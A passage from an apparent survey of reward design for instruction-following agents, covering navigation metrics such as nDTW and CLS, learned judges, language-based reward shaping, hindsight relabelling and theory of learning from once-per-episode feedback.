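$$\text{CLS} = \text{PC} \cdot \frac{E}{E + |E - L(q)|}$$

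Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, proposed a score that also depends on the order of the points. Dynamic time warping, long used in speech processing, aligns two sequences that may progress at different speeds. An alignment $W$ starts by pairing the two first points and ends by pairing the two last ones. Each step in between moves forward by one point in either sequence or in both. Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW) uses the alignment with the smallest total distance:

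$$\text{nDTW} = \exp\Big(-\frac{\min_W \sum_{(i,j) \in W} d(r_i, q_j)}{n\,\delta}\Big)$$

A program finds this minimum by filling in a table. The smallest total distance for aligning the first $i$ reference points with the first $j$ path points is $d(r_i, q_j)$ plus the smallest of the entries for $(i-1, j)$, $(i, j-1)$ and $(i-1, j-1)$. Multiplying nDTW by $S$ gives SDTW, which is zero for failures.

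Suppose agents can walk only along the edges of a 4-metre square courtyard with corners A, B, C and D. The instruction describes a 12-metre route from A through B and C to D. One agent follows it, and another walks directly from A to D.

| Path | Success | SPL | CLS | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| A, D | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

For the shortcut, A and D each contribute 1 to the coverage. B and C are 4 metres from the nearest point on the path, so each contributes $e^{-4/3} = 0.264$, and the coverage is $2.527/4 = 0.632$. The expected length is $0.632 \times 12 = 7.58$ metres. The actual length is 4 metres, which gives a length score of $7.58/(7.58 + 3.58) = 0.679$ and a CLS of 0.43. For nDTW, the best alignment pairs A and B with A, and C and D with D. The total distance is 8 metres, so the nDTW is $e^{-8/12} = 0.51$.

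Now suppose the route continues from D back to A. An agent that walks this loop in the wrong direction visits every point and covers the right distance, so its CLS is 1, but its nDTW is 0.34. Ilharco and colleagues give the example of a robot that must pick up a newspaper at the front door, leave it in the bedroom and return. It cannot do this if it visits the rooms in reverse order.

They also asked people to rank simulated paths by how much they would want a robot to take each one when told to follow a given route. Excluding ties, nDTW matched the rankings better than CLS did for 162 sets of paths, and CLS matched them better for 46.

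### Training for the goal or for the route

Jain and colleagues trained one agent to reach the goal and another to follow the route. Both first imitated the reference routes, then learned with a mix of REINFORCE and some further imitation. At each step, the goal-oriented agent's reward was the reduction in its distance to the goal, in metres, and it received 1 at the end for success. The route-oriented agent received a reward only at the end, equal to 1 for success plus its CLS. The table shows percentages for R4R in unfamiliar buildings. In one test, the trained agents received only the last five tokens of the instruction, and in another they received none of it.

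| Reward and instruction | Success | SPL | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, full text | 28.6 | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| Goal, last five tokens | 23.4 | 4.5 | 20.4 |
| Goal, no text | 19.0 | 2.3 | 17.4 |
| Route, full text | 26.1 | 7.7 | 34.6 |
| Route, last five tokens | 18.9 | 5.6 | 25.3 |
| Route, no text | 15.5 | 4.9 | 23.0 |
| Random moves | 13.8 | 2.2 | 22.3 |

The goal-oriented agent followed the routes no better with the full text than with only the last five tokens, and its CLS was lower than that of random moves. Its paths averaged 32.5 metres, much longer than the described routes, so it was not simply taking shortcuts. The reward did little to discourage such wandering, because the penalty for walking away from the goal and the reward for walking back cancel out, apart from a discount on later rewards.

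On R2R the two agents scored much closer together, with success rates of 41.1% and 40.8% and CLS of 47.4% and 50.9%, so a researcher who used only that dataset could easily have missed the problem.

Ilharco and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own implementation and rewards based on nDTW. With $g$ for the goal, the goal-oriented reward for a move from $q_i$ to $q_{i+1}$ was

$$d(q_i, g) - d(q_{i+1}, g)$$

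with an additional $+1$ at the end for success or $-1$ for failure. The route-oriented reward for the same move was proportional to the gain in nDTW,

$$\text{nDTW}(r, q_{1..i+1}) - \text{nDTW}(r, q_{1..i})$$

with an additional $1 - d(q_m, g)/\delta$ at the end if the agent succeeded, and nothing otherwise. The table shows their results in unfamiliar buildings, in percent. SED is success weighted by edit distance, which compares the two paths move by move and treats a near miss like any other wrong move.

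| Dataset and agent | Success | SPL | SED | CLS | nDTW | SDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, random | 5.1 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 29.0 | 27.9 | 3.6 |
| R2R, goal | 43.7 | 38.4 | 31.9 | 53.5 | 54.4 | 36.1 |
| R2R, route | 44.4 | 41.4 | 33.9 | 57.5 | 58.3 | 38.3 |
| R4R, random | 13.7 | 2.2 | 16.5 | 22.3 | 18.5 | 4.1 |
| R4R, goal | 28.7 | 15.0 | 9.6 | 33.4 | 26.9 | 11.4 |
| R4R, route | 28.5 | 21.4 | 9.4 | 35.4 | 30.4 | 12.6 |

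The largest difference on R4R is in SPL, which rose from 15.0 to 21.4. Ilharco and colleagues attribute this entirely to the route-oriented agent's paths being closer in length to the reference routes, and they warn against reading it as better instruction following. An agent that followed every R4R route exactly would have an SPL of only about 50%, since the routes are on average twice as long as necessary. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, SPL fell when the agent followed the routes better.

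The scores that do measure fidelity rose by much less, nDTW by 3.5 points and CLS by 2.0. Jain and colleagues had found a larger CLS gain, 14.2 points, mainly because their goal-oriented agent scored 20.4%, compared with 33.4% for the later one. The two goal rewards were nearly the same, so other training details apparently mattered a great deal. Both experiments favour the route reward, but the size of its benefit is uncertain.

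In *BabyWalk*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2020) took agents trained on R4R and tested them on even longer routes, made by joining three or four R2R routes. The route-oriented agent again did better than the goal-oriented one, but both did much worse than agents trained on routes of that length.

### Agents without text or images

In 2009, a puzzle agent without access to the tutorials had solved a third of its puzzles. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) ran a similar test on R2R by replacing the text, the images or both with zeros during training and testing. Every agent still knew its previous action and which moves were possible. They trained the agents with either teacher forcing or student forcing. In teacher forcing, the agent always continues along the reference route, whatever move it predicts. In student forcing, it follows its own sampled moves and learns the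 best next move from wherever it ends up. The table shows success rates in familiar and unfamiliar buildings.

| Input | Teacher, familiar | Teacher, unfamiliar | Student, familiar | Student, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images | 27.1 | 19.6 | 38.6 | 21.8 |
| Text only | 23.0 | 22.1 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| Images only | 21.2 | 16.6 | 30.6 | 13.3 |
| Neither | 18.5 | 17.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Random direction, then forward | 15.9 | 16.3 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

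With teacher forcing, the agent without images did better in unfamiliar buildings than the full agent, and even the agent with neither input slightly beat the random baseline. Thomason and colleagues attribute this partly to regularities in the routes, such as a typical number of forward moves. With student forcing, the full agent was clearly best in unfamiliar buildings. In familiar buildings, however, the agent without text reached about four fifths of the full agent's success rate, so a high score there is weak evidence that an agent uses its instructions.

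Ku and colleagues designed their dataset, Room-Across-Room (RxR), to remove these regularities. It has 126,069 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu. A program first chose a sequence of rooms and then the shortest path through them, so 44.5% of the routes are not the shortest way to the goal. Route lengths also vary much more than in R2R. An agent trained without text succeeded on 7.8% of the instructions in unfamiliar buildings, compared with 8.8% for a random walk. On the English instructions, an agent without images succeeded on 16.0% and the full agent on 22.2%. An agent that knows only which moves are possible can still use phrases such as "turn left" and "go upstairs".

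### When the user only wants to get there

A person who asks for directions often cares only about the destination, so a shortcut serves them better than the described route. For R2R, Anderson and colleagues asked crowd workers to write directions that would let a robot find the goal, and told them that the robot need not follow the exact path. Many R2R shortcuts may therefore do what the writer wanted.

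Whether the route matters depends on the instruction. "Wait in the kitchen" leaves the route open, while the newspaper errand fixes an order of rooms. Directions can also lead around a danger, as in the mazes with traps, and Jain and colleagues mention rescue robots whose direct path may cross an area at risk of collapse. The set of faithful trajectories, $\mathcal{F}(x)$, may therefore contain every path to the goal for one instruction and only a few for another. The human rankings that favoured nDTW don't show whether the route matters for a particular request, because the question put to the raters presupposed that the person had asked for a specific route.

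Rewarding an agent for matching a single reference route can also be too strict. When people followed the RxR instructions in unfamiliar buildings, they reached the goal 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the language, but their nDTW, which measures how closely a path matches the reference route, was only about 78% to 82%. Ku and colleagues note that an instruction can have several correct interpretations. A reward based on one route therefore gives less than full credit to some paths that follow the instruction.

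Like the step-by-step reward in the maze, a route reward depends on annotation, because every training instruction needs a reference route. R2R and RxR have these routes because a program chose them before anyone wrote the instructions. For a new request from a user, there may be only a destination to check, and sometimes not even that. When a reference route exists, the agent can also imitate it directly, as the agents in both reward comparisons did before reinforcement learning.

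### Rewards and scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often choose metrics to suit the instructions. *Query, Align, and Distill* (2026) uses success rate and SPL for R2R but adds nDTW and SDTW for RxR. For two datasets whose instructions describe a target object and its location, it also scores whether the agent identifies the object. SPL is still widely used, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it a key metric because it combines success with efficiency.

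Ye, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ETP-R1*, apply the same distinction to rewards. Their agent navigates versions of R2R and RxR in which it moves continuously instead of jumping between viewpoints. After imitation training, it learns from groups of eight attempts, like the command-line agents of Yao and colleagues. With $d_{\text{final}}$ for the remaining distance to the goal in metres, the rewards are

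$$R_{\text{R2R}} = \mathbb{1}(d_{\text{final}} < 1.5) + \text{SPL} - \frac{d_{\text{final}}}{6}$$

$$R_{\text{RxR}} = \text{nDTW} + \text{SDTW} + \text{gSPL} - \frac{d_{\text{final}}}{6}$$

gSPL replaces the shortest distance in SPL with the length of the reference route. Ye and colleagues explain that ordinary SPL would encourage the agent to take shortcuts on RxR. In the courtyard example, the shortcut scores 2 and the faithful path 1.33 under the R2R reward, while the shortcut scores 2.03 and the faithful path 3 under the RxR reward. Both paths have a gSPL of 1, so gSPL only removes the bonus for the shortcut, and the nDTW and SDTW terms penalize it.

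On RxR in unfamiliar buildings, reinforcement learning raised success from 58.3% to 59.9% and nDTW from 63.8% to 65.3%. Ye and colleagues did not train an RxR agent with ordinary SPL for comparison, so these gains don't show how much the choice of reward contributed.

Other systems reward efficiency or agreement with reference data. Once the agent can reach an instruction's goal, *Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (2026) rewards shorter paths, using a term based on SPL. This is harmless if the instruction describes the shortest route, but it penalises the agent for following an instruction that describes a detour. *VLN-R1* (2025) uses graded rewards instead of an all-or-nothing reward for matching the reference output, but these still need a reference.

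## From 2018: extra feedback drawn from descriptions of behaviour

A person or a program can describe an agent's behaviour after it has happened, instead of preparing a reference route for every instruction. From 2018, researchers used such descriptions in two ways to make a final reward less sparse. Some trained a second model to judge whether an agent's behaviour fits its instruction. Others kept the behaviour of a failed attempt and replaced its instruction with one the attempt had fulfilled.

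### A judge trained on examples of finished tasks

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) addresses the difficulty of writing a program that checks whether an instruction has been carried out. For "build an L-like shape from red blocks", the program has to recognise the shape in any position and orientation and ignore the other blocks. The paper's method, AGILE, learns the check from instructions paired with images of states that satisfy them. Unlike MeRL, which learned only an auxiliary reward and used validation success to do so, AGILE needs no success signal from the environment.

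The judge $D(x,s)$ estimates the probability that state $s$ satisfies instruction $x$. At each step, the agent receives a reward of 1 if $D(x,s) > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. The judge's positive examples come from the dataset, and its negative examples are states that the agent itself has recently visited, paired with the instruction it had at the time. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{dataset}}\big[\log D(x,s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\log\big(1 - D(x,s)\big)\big]$$

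The agent and the judge learn at the same time. If the agent finds a state that the judge wrongly accepts, that state becomes a negative example and the judge learns to reject it.

The same thing happens to real successes. Suppose a state makes up a share $p$ of the dataset's examples for an instruction and a share $q$ of the agent's states for it. If the instruction is equally common in both sources, the loss is lowest at $D = p/(p+q)$. As the agent learns to produce the correct arrangement, $q$ rises and the score falls. A correct arrangement that makes up 1% of the examples and 2% of the agent's states gets a score of 1/3 and no reward.

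Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the negative examples by the judge's score and discard the highest-scoring ones, which are the most likely to be successes. The best setting kept only the lowest 25%. When they kept more, training started faster but performance deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps. Discarding too many also harms training, because the most convincing failures are the most useful negative examples.

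The tests of AGILE used a 5-by-5 grid where the agent moves coloured blocks. One task had 990 instructions in a formal language, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes on this task and learned faster than the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained with the true reward. That algorithm reached 99.9% when it also had to predict rewards as a side task. AGILE's judge needed more than 100,000 examples for the best results. With 8,000, the agent succeeded in about 60% of episodes.

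In a harder task, the agent had to form shapes such as lines and circles. The 36 instructions have about 390 million correct end states, of which AGILE was given 100,000. Nobody wrote a program to check success, so the researchers inspected the final states of 200 episodes and counted 58% as correct. The agent succeeded in 92% of episodes when only the four blocks it needed were present, but in 24% when there were also four blocks of another colour.

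A trained judge can also stay useful after the environment changes and the policy it trained starts to fail. When Bahdanau and colleagues made red squares immovable, success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. Training the policy further with the old judge, which was no longer updated, raised success to 69.3%. The old judge still applied because the change affected how the instructions could be carried out but not what they meant.

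### Reward for actions that match the words

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the environment's final reward and used language to provide earlier feedback. Their agent played parts of the video game Montezuma's Revenge and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a set position. It also received a description of how to get there, such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left".

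Their network, LEARN, looks at the share of steps on which the agent has used each of the game's 18 actions so far. It outputs a probability $p_R$ that these shares are related to the description and a probability $p_U$ that they are not. To train it, crowd workers described three-second clips of people playing, which gave 6,870 descriptions. The negative examples paired a clip with the description of another clip, or a description with random action shares. With $f_t$ for the action shares at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less, the extra reward is

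$$\gamma\,\phi(f_t) - \phi(f_{t-1}), \qquad \phi(f) = p_R(f) - p_U(f)$$

This reward is positive when the latest action improves the match. Over 500,000 steps, the agent completed its task 1,529 times on average with the reward and 903 times without it. That is a gain of 69%, although the paper gives it as 60%. Learning was significantly faster on 11 of the 15 tasks and significantly slower on one. Two of the three descriptions for that task contained the word "jump", which LEARN matched poorly to actions. Goyal and colleagues suspect that people use the word for three separate actions in the game: jumping on the spot, to the left and to the right.

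Action shares also omit the order of the actions. In the maze, "Right Up Up Right" and "Up Right Right Up" have the same shares, so LEARN would give both finished routes the same score. LEARN has no information about objects either, so it cannot distinguish jumping over a skull from jumping over nothing.

In *PixL2R*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) replaced the action shares with video of a simulated robot arm from three viewpoints. For scenes with several objects, the negative examples paired the video with a description of a task involving an object that was present but that the robot did not use. With random descriptions, the named object would usually be missing from the video, and the network could have learned to check whether the object was visible instead of whether the robot was using it. The language reward made learning more efficient, even when the agent already had a hand-designed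 reward for progress.

### When extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged

LEARN and PixL2R both use potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. The function $\phi$, called the potential, gives each state a score, and the extra reward is the discounted change in that score. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$$

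The agent's actions do not affect $\phi(s_0)$. If the potential is set to zero when the episode ends, the total bonus is the same for every trajectory from that start, so it cannot change which policy is best. Without this condition, an agent could keep part of the bonus by ending a failed episode in a state with high potential.

A bonus equal to $\phi$ at every step would be much riskier. An agent told to jump to the left could keep collecting it by doing so repeatedly without reaching the goal. With shaping, and ignoring the discount, an agent gains 0.4 when it raises the potential from 0.2 to 0.6 and loses 0.4 if the potential falls back to 0.2. The goal-oriented navigation agents of 2019 used a shaping reward of this kind, with the negative distance to the goal as the potential.

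The potential must also be a function of the state. The game's screen does not show which actions the agent has taken, so Goyal and colleagues added a count of past actions to the state in their proof.

The guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it, as the slower task shows. Shaping also preserves any ambiguity in the original reward. If two routes through the maze are equally good under the final reward, they remain equally good after shaping, although the agent may find one of them sooner. AGILE's judge replaces the environment's reward, so it could distinguish an accidental success from an intended one if its examples showed the difference. But because of that replacement, the best policy under the judge isn't guaranteed to be a good one.

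### What a mistaken judge teaches

Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and a judge accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge rewards 90 successes and 495 failures, so only 15% of the rewarded attempts are successes. A stricter judge that accepts half of the successes and 0.1% of the failures rewards 50 successes and about 10 failures. It misses more successes, but 83% of its rewards are correct. False positives matter most when success is rare, which is when an agent most needs the extra feedback. If the agent can repeat a failed behaviour that the judge accepts, training will make that behaviour more common.

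*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) tested this with simulated judges and concluded that false positives do more harm than false negatives. One judge rewarded later tasks in the instructions even when the agent had not done the earlier ones. The agent got stuck repeating ineffective actions.

Bahdanau and colleagues viewed false positives more favourably. Their judge produced 20% to 50% false positives early in training, and they suggest that these easy rewards helped the agent get started. The difference may be that AGILE's judge keeps learning from the agent's own states. An error that the agent exploits can then become a negative example, whereas a fixed judge repeats its error throughout training.

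Many current judges are vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and can assess whether a robot has completed its task. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) trained agents only on such a model's reward and recorded the true reward for comparison. Both rewards rose, with a steady gap between them. The agents did not exploit the judge during training, though they could have done so with longer training.

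*RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of large errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer as required.

*VLAW* (2026) uses a stricter judge, like the one in the calculation above. A small vision-language model that answered yes or no about robot videos accepted too many failed attempts, so *VLAW* counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 videos with human labels, this substantially reduced the false positives. A higher threshold rejects more doubtful attempts, but a failure still passes if the model gives "yes" a high enough probability. *CriticHack* (2026) tests visual rewards while a robot's policy is being optimised against them.

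### Storing a failure as a success

Suppose an agent is told to lift the banana and lifts a lemon. The reward is 0, so an agent trained with REINFORCE without a baseline learns nothing from the attempt. Hindsight relabelling stores the same actions a second time with the instruction "lift the lemon" and a reward of 1. If the agent picks one of ten objects at random, only about one attempt in ten fits its original instruction, but every attempt that lifts something fits some instruction. The agent learns from the lemon episode how to lift things and what "lemon" means. It learns "banana" from episodes in which it happens to lift one.

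The idea comes from *Hindsight Experience Replay*, which Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2017 for goals such as positions in space. There the new goal is simply a state that the agent reached. With language, something has to turn the outcome into a sentence. (Some later methods for language-model agents use hindsight only to score individual turns and leave the instruction as it was.)

In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019), the simulator supplies the sentence. The agent pushes objects around a table to make a statement true, such as one about a ball behind a green sphere. If it makes a different statement true, a program with access to the exact state replaces the original instruction with that statement. After training, the agent carried out about 21.5 instructions per 100-step episode, compared with 0.2 for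 random actions, and it did much worse without this relabelling.

Jiang and colleagues trained an agent without any instruction that had "red" in its first half. The agent still carried out 8.1 of these instructions per episode, but this was far fewer than the 20.1 it managed on the training instructions. The method depends on a program that can describe every state, which is possible in a simulated world of coloured shapes but not in a real kitchen.

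In *HIGhER*, Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019) trained an instruction generator on the agent's own successes. If the agent earns the reward for "Fetch a tiny light blue ball", that sentence must describe the object it picked up, so the final state and the sentence form a training pair. The generator then writes new instructions for failed attempts. No person or other program has to provide descriptions, but the agent must first succeed often enough by itself. Cideron and colleagues waited for 1,000 successes before using the generator, which by then got only about 18% of its instructions right.

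Its accuracy eventually reached 78%. The agent's success rate came close to the 40% reached with perfect relabelling, while an agent without relabelling stayed at about 10%. In a separate test, the researchers changed each of the four attributes (such as colour and size) in perfect descriptions with probability 0.5. Only about 6% of the instructions were then completely right, but the agent still did 80% as well as with perfect ones. An average of 1.7 attributes was enough to identify an object, so a partly correct sentence could still be useful.

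A pretrained vision-language model removes the need for early successes. In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) had an agent lift objects in a simulated house about 10,000 times. They showed Flamingo, one such model, the last image of each attempt and asked what the object was. They used its answers to write new instructions for the attempts, and the agent learned by imitating its own actions under those instructions. Its success rate with ten unfamiliar object names rose from 7.1% to 64.4%, compared with 97.9% when the simulator provided the names.

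More accurate labels did not always produce a better agent. When Sumers and colleagues included 32 labelled examples in the question, Flamingo named the right object more often, but the agent did worse:

| Flamingo's labels | Labels with the right name | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 54.7% | 64.4% |
| No examples, most confident half | – | 66.1% |
| 32 examples | 77.2% | 52.9% |
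| 32 examples, most confident half | – | 78.6% |

Without examples, Flamingo's wrong labels were often words that no test instruction used, such as "ping pong paddle" for a racket, so they did little harm. With examples, Flamingo guessed one of the ten names even when it was unsure, often the name of an object in the background. An agent that learns "lift a car" from attempts that lifted a chair is worse off than one with fewer training examples for cars. The random errors in Cideron and colleagues' test may have done less damage because they did not favour any particular wrong word.

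Text descriptions of the agent's behaviour can serve the same purpose as images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave a language model a written record of what the agent saw and did in the survival game Craftax, and asked it which instruction the agent had been following (*Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, 2025). The agent learned to complete about 10 of the game's 22 tasks at least some of the time, while the agents it was compared with, including one trained on the game's true reward, managed fewer than four.

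This method still has to decide when the agent has completed a proposed instruction. It does so by checking whether a numerical representation of the agent's latest step is similar enough to that of the instruction. With a low similarity threshold, the agent learned faster at first but also earned rewards for partly finished tasks, which hindered it later.

### True of the outcome, wrong about the words

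An agent that has lifted a banana has also lifted something yellow, a piece of fruit and an object from the table. All of these descriptions are true, but as instructions they would require different behaviour in another room. Suppose the lemon is the only yellow object in training, and the labelling model always labels it "something yellow". The agent can then learn the phrase as another name for a lemon, even though every label is correct. If it has learned this and is told to lift something yellow, it will choose a green lemon over a yellow car.

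This is the reverse of the ambiguity of spurious programs, because one outcome fits several instructions. Sumers and colleagues used a remedy similar to inventing new tables. They coloured each of five objects at random from a set of five colours, so "yellow" no longer went with any one object. They then labelled the same attempts twice, once by asking what the object was and once by asking for its colour. The agent trained on names reached 83.0% and the one trained on colours 80.6%.

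The question asked of the labelling model determined what the agent learned, and the researchers could choose a suitable one because they knew which instructions would come later. Some descriptions depend on knowledge that no image contains, so for "Lift something John Doe likes", Sumers and colleagues had to state his preferences in the prompt. When asked whether an object was food or a toy, Flamingo often labelled the simulated food a toy, which was arguably true but not what the instruction meant.

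### Robots and navigation in 2026

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies relabelling to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Like the command-line agents of Yao and colleagues, the robot learns from groups of eight attempts, so the model is not updated if all eight attempts at "Put the green container in the bowl" fail.

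If the group's average reward is below 0.8, a vision-language model labels one of the failed attempts with an instruction that matches what the robot did, such as "put the tape in the bowl". It then scores all eight attempts against this new instruction. If the robot put the tape in the bowl in three of them, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484. The three successes get an advantage of about +1.29 and the others about −0.77, so the group now produces an update.

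Xu and colleagues restrict the labels in several ways. The model receives a list of the objects in the scene, and it can output "Nothing" if the robot did not touch anything. When it scores the attempts, it can mark one as uncertain, which gives a reward of 0.5. Removing any of these options reduced the benefit. They also cap the relabelled part of the training objective, so that unusually large terms, which may come from bad labels, cannot dominate an update.

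Another problem is that the robot chooses its actions under one instruction but learns from them under another. The exact correction multiplies a probability ratio for every step up to the current one. Even a ratio of 0.94 at each of 436 steps gives a product of about two in a trillion, and the median product in Xu and colleagues' data was about that small. They therefore use only the current step's ratio, which introduces some bias but keeps the updates stable.

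On simulated tasks, their method needed about a fifth as many attempts to match the final performance of ordinary group-based training. It also beat a learned judge that rewarded progress towards the original instruction, which suggests that relabelling helps more when the robot makes little such progress. On one task with a real robot arm, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% without relabelling.

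Rewarding the robot for reaching for the tape could conceivably have taught it to do so whatever the instruction. Xu and colleagues tested for this kind of distraction in a simulated microwave-closing task, where the robot at first tended to go for a mug. By the end of training, it no longer went for the mug when told to close the microwave, and it succeeded 94% of the time. When they shuffled the new instructions among the groups but kept the actions and rewards the same, the robot succeeded 0% of the time. It had therefore learned from the match between words and behaviour, not just from receiving more rewards.

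These restrictions mainly remove false labels. Among true labels, the prompt specifies short, generic names and gives the example of shortening "akita_black_bowl_1" to "bowl". This makes the labels consistent but drops the colour, so the robot cannot learn from such a label which bowl is the black one.

In navigation, the new instruction has to describe a whole route. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, let an agent wander from the reference route and have a vision-language model write directions for the path it took. The prompt includes one human-written example, so that the new directions resemble real ones in style and detail. The agent then imitates its own path under these directions, in addition to its usual training:

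$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hindsight}}$$

Each path has its own weight $\lambda$, which measures how well the images match both the full directions and the landmarks named in them. A path past a large mirror to a kitchen counter received a weight of 0.53, and one without distinctive landmarks received 0.22.

The method raised success on R2R in unfamiliar buildings from 57.2% to 62.6%. With a fixed weight, success was 59.1% for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 58.6% for $\lambda = 1$. Kim and colleagues conclude that adapting the weight to each path works better. But their adaptive weights averaged about 0.3, and they report no results for a fixed weight near that value, so part of the gain may come from a better average weight.

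The weight also ignores the order of the images. The overall match uses their average, and each landmark match uses only the best image, so reversing the path would not change the weight. Directions that name the right mirror and counter in the wrong order can therefore still receive a high weight. On RxR, where instructions are much longer and describe the route in more detail, success rose by only one percentage point.

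## From 2021: what theory says about learning from a final reward

Learned judges and hindsight relabelling give an agent more feedback than the final reward contains. Other researchers have studied how much an agent loses when it receives only one score per attempt.

Getting feedback only at the end can greatly increase the number of tries needed. A combination lock with 16 steps and 4 choices at each step has $4^{16}$ combinations, about 4.3 billion. If the lock clicks after every correct choice, a person can solve it one step at a time, in at most 64 tries. If it gives no feedback until the end, the person may have to try every combination, because only one opens the lock and each failure rules out only the combination just tried. The sixteen-move maze has just as many possible sequences, but thousands of them reach the goal.

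Two things can make a task much easier than this: a final score that reflects partial success, and data that already contain good behaviour.

### When the final score is a sum

Suppose the lock displays the number of correct choices after each attempt. A person can start with any combination and then change one choice at a time. There are three alternatives at each of the 16 steps, so 49 attempts are enough to find the right combination.

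The same reasoning works for any score that is the sum of separate scores for each step. Suppose an agent chooses A or B, and then C or D. The sequence AC scores 5, AD scores 3, and BC scores 4. Replacing C with D lowers the score by 2 and replacing A with B lowers it by 1, so BD must score 2, although the agent has never tried it. The individual scores remain unknown, because A = 3, B = 2, C = 2 and D = 0 fit the totals, but so do A = 2, B = 1, C = 3 and D = 1. Both give every sequence the same total, so the agent can still choose the best one.

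Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, extended this idea to noisy rewards. Their environment has $S$ states and $A$ actions, and an episode lasts $T$ steps. Each step has a reward between 0 and 1, whose average $r(s,a)$ depends only on the state and action. The agent sees which states and actions occurred, but only the total reward $V_k$ of episode $k$. With $d_k(s,a)$ for the number of times the pair occurred in that episode, the agent estimates the rewards by regression:

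$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_k \Big(\sum_{s,a} d_k(s,a)\,r(s,a) - V_k\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)^2$$

The last term keeps the estimates stable when there is little data. The paper bounds regret, which is the total shortfall in expected reward over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and is for the case where $SA$ is at least $T$.

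| Feedback | Environment's dynamics | Method | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Known | Optimism | $SAT\sqrt{K}$ |
| Total | Known | Random perturbation | $(SA)^{3/2}T\sqrt{K}$ |
| Total | Unknown | Both combined | $S^2A^{3/2}T^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$ |
| Every step | Unknown | Best possible | $T\sqrt{SAK}$ |

An optimistic agent chooses the policy that would be best if its uncertain estimates were too low. Finding this policy is computationally hard in general, so the second method adds random noise to the estimated rewards and plans as if the result were true. In every row, regret grows with the square root of $K$, so four times as many episodes halve the average shortfall per episode. Regret grows only polynomially with episode length, whereas the number of combinations of the lock grows exponentially with the lock's length.

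These bounds do not apply to REINFORCE, even though it can use the same totals. Efroni and colleagues note that where exploration is difficult, the number of attempts policy-gradient methods need may grow exponentially with the length of the episode. They conjecture that an exploration bonus would fix this.

### A single yes or no

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, studied a final reward of 0 or 1. They assume that the probability of success follows a logistic model:

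$$P(R = 1 \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \phi(\tau)}}$$

The agent knows the feature vector $\phi(\tau)$ of each trajectory $\tau$ but has to learn the weight vector $w$. Each feature vector has norm at most 1, and $w$ has norm at most $B$, which is known. The features can describe the trajectory as a whole, so the best action at a step may depend on everything the agent has done before.

Regret again grows with $\sqrt{K}$ and with powers of $S$, $A$, $T$ and the number of features. It also grows with $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the inverse of the logistic curve's smallest slope. The slope is $p(1-p)$ at success probability $p$, so if some trajectories succeed only once in a thousand attempts, $\kappa$ is at least about 1,000. The value of $\kappa$ can grow exponentially with $B$.

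The lock fits this model only if $\kappa$ is enormous. Suppose every choice at every step has its own feature, the right combination succeeds with probability 0.99, and any combination with one mistake succeeds with probability 0.01. Each mistake then lowers $w \cdot \phi$ by at least 9.2, and sixteen mistakes lower it by at least 147. This makes $\kappa$ greater than $10^{61}$, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

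The algorithm behind the $\sqrt{K}$ bound may also be too slow to run. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version with regret proportional to $K^{2/3}$. It requires features that add up over the steps and an environment where the agent can explore every combination of them.

### Coverage

An agent can also learn offline, from a fixed set of past trajectories. It can't try anything new, so the data must already include good behaviour often enough to learn from. Researchers call this condition coverage. They measure it by comparing the policy $\pi$ that they want to evaluate or learn with the policy $\mu$ that collected the data:

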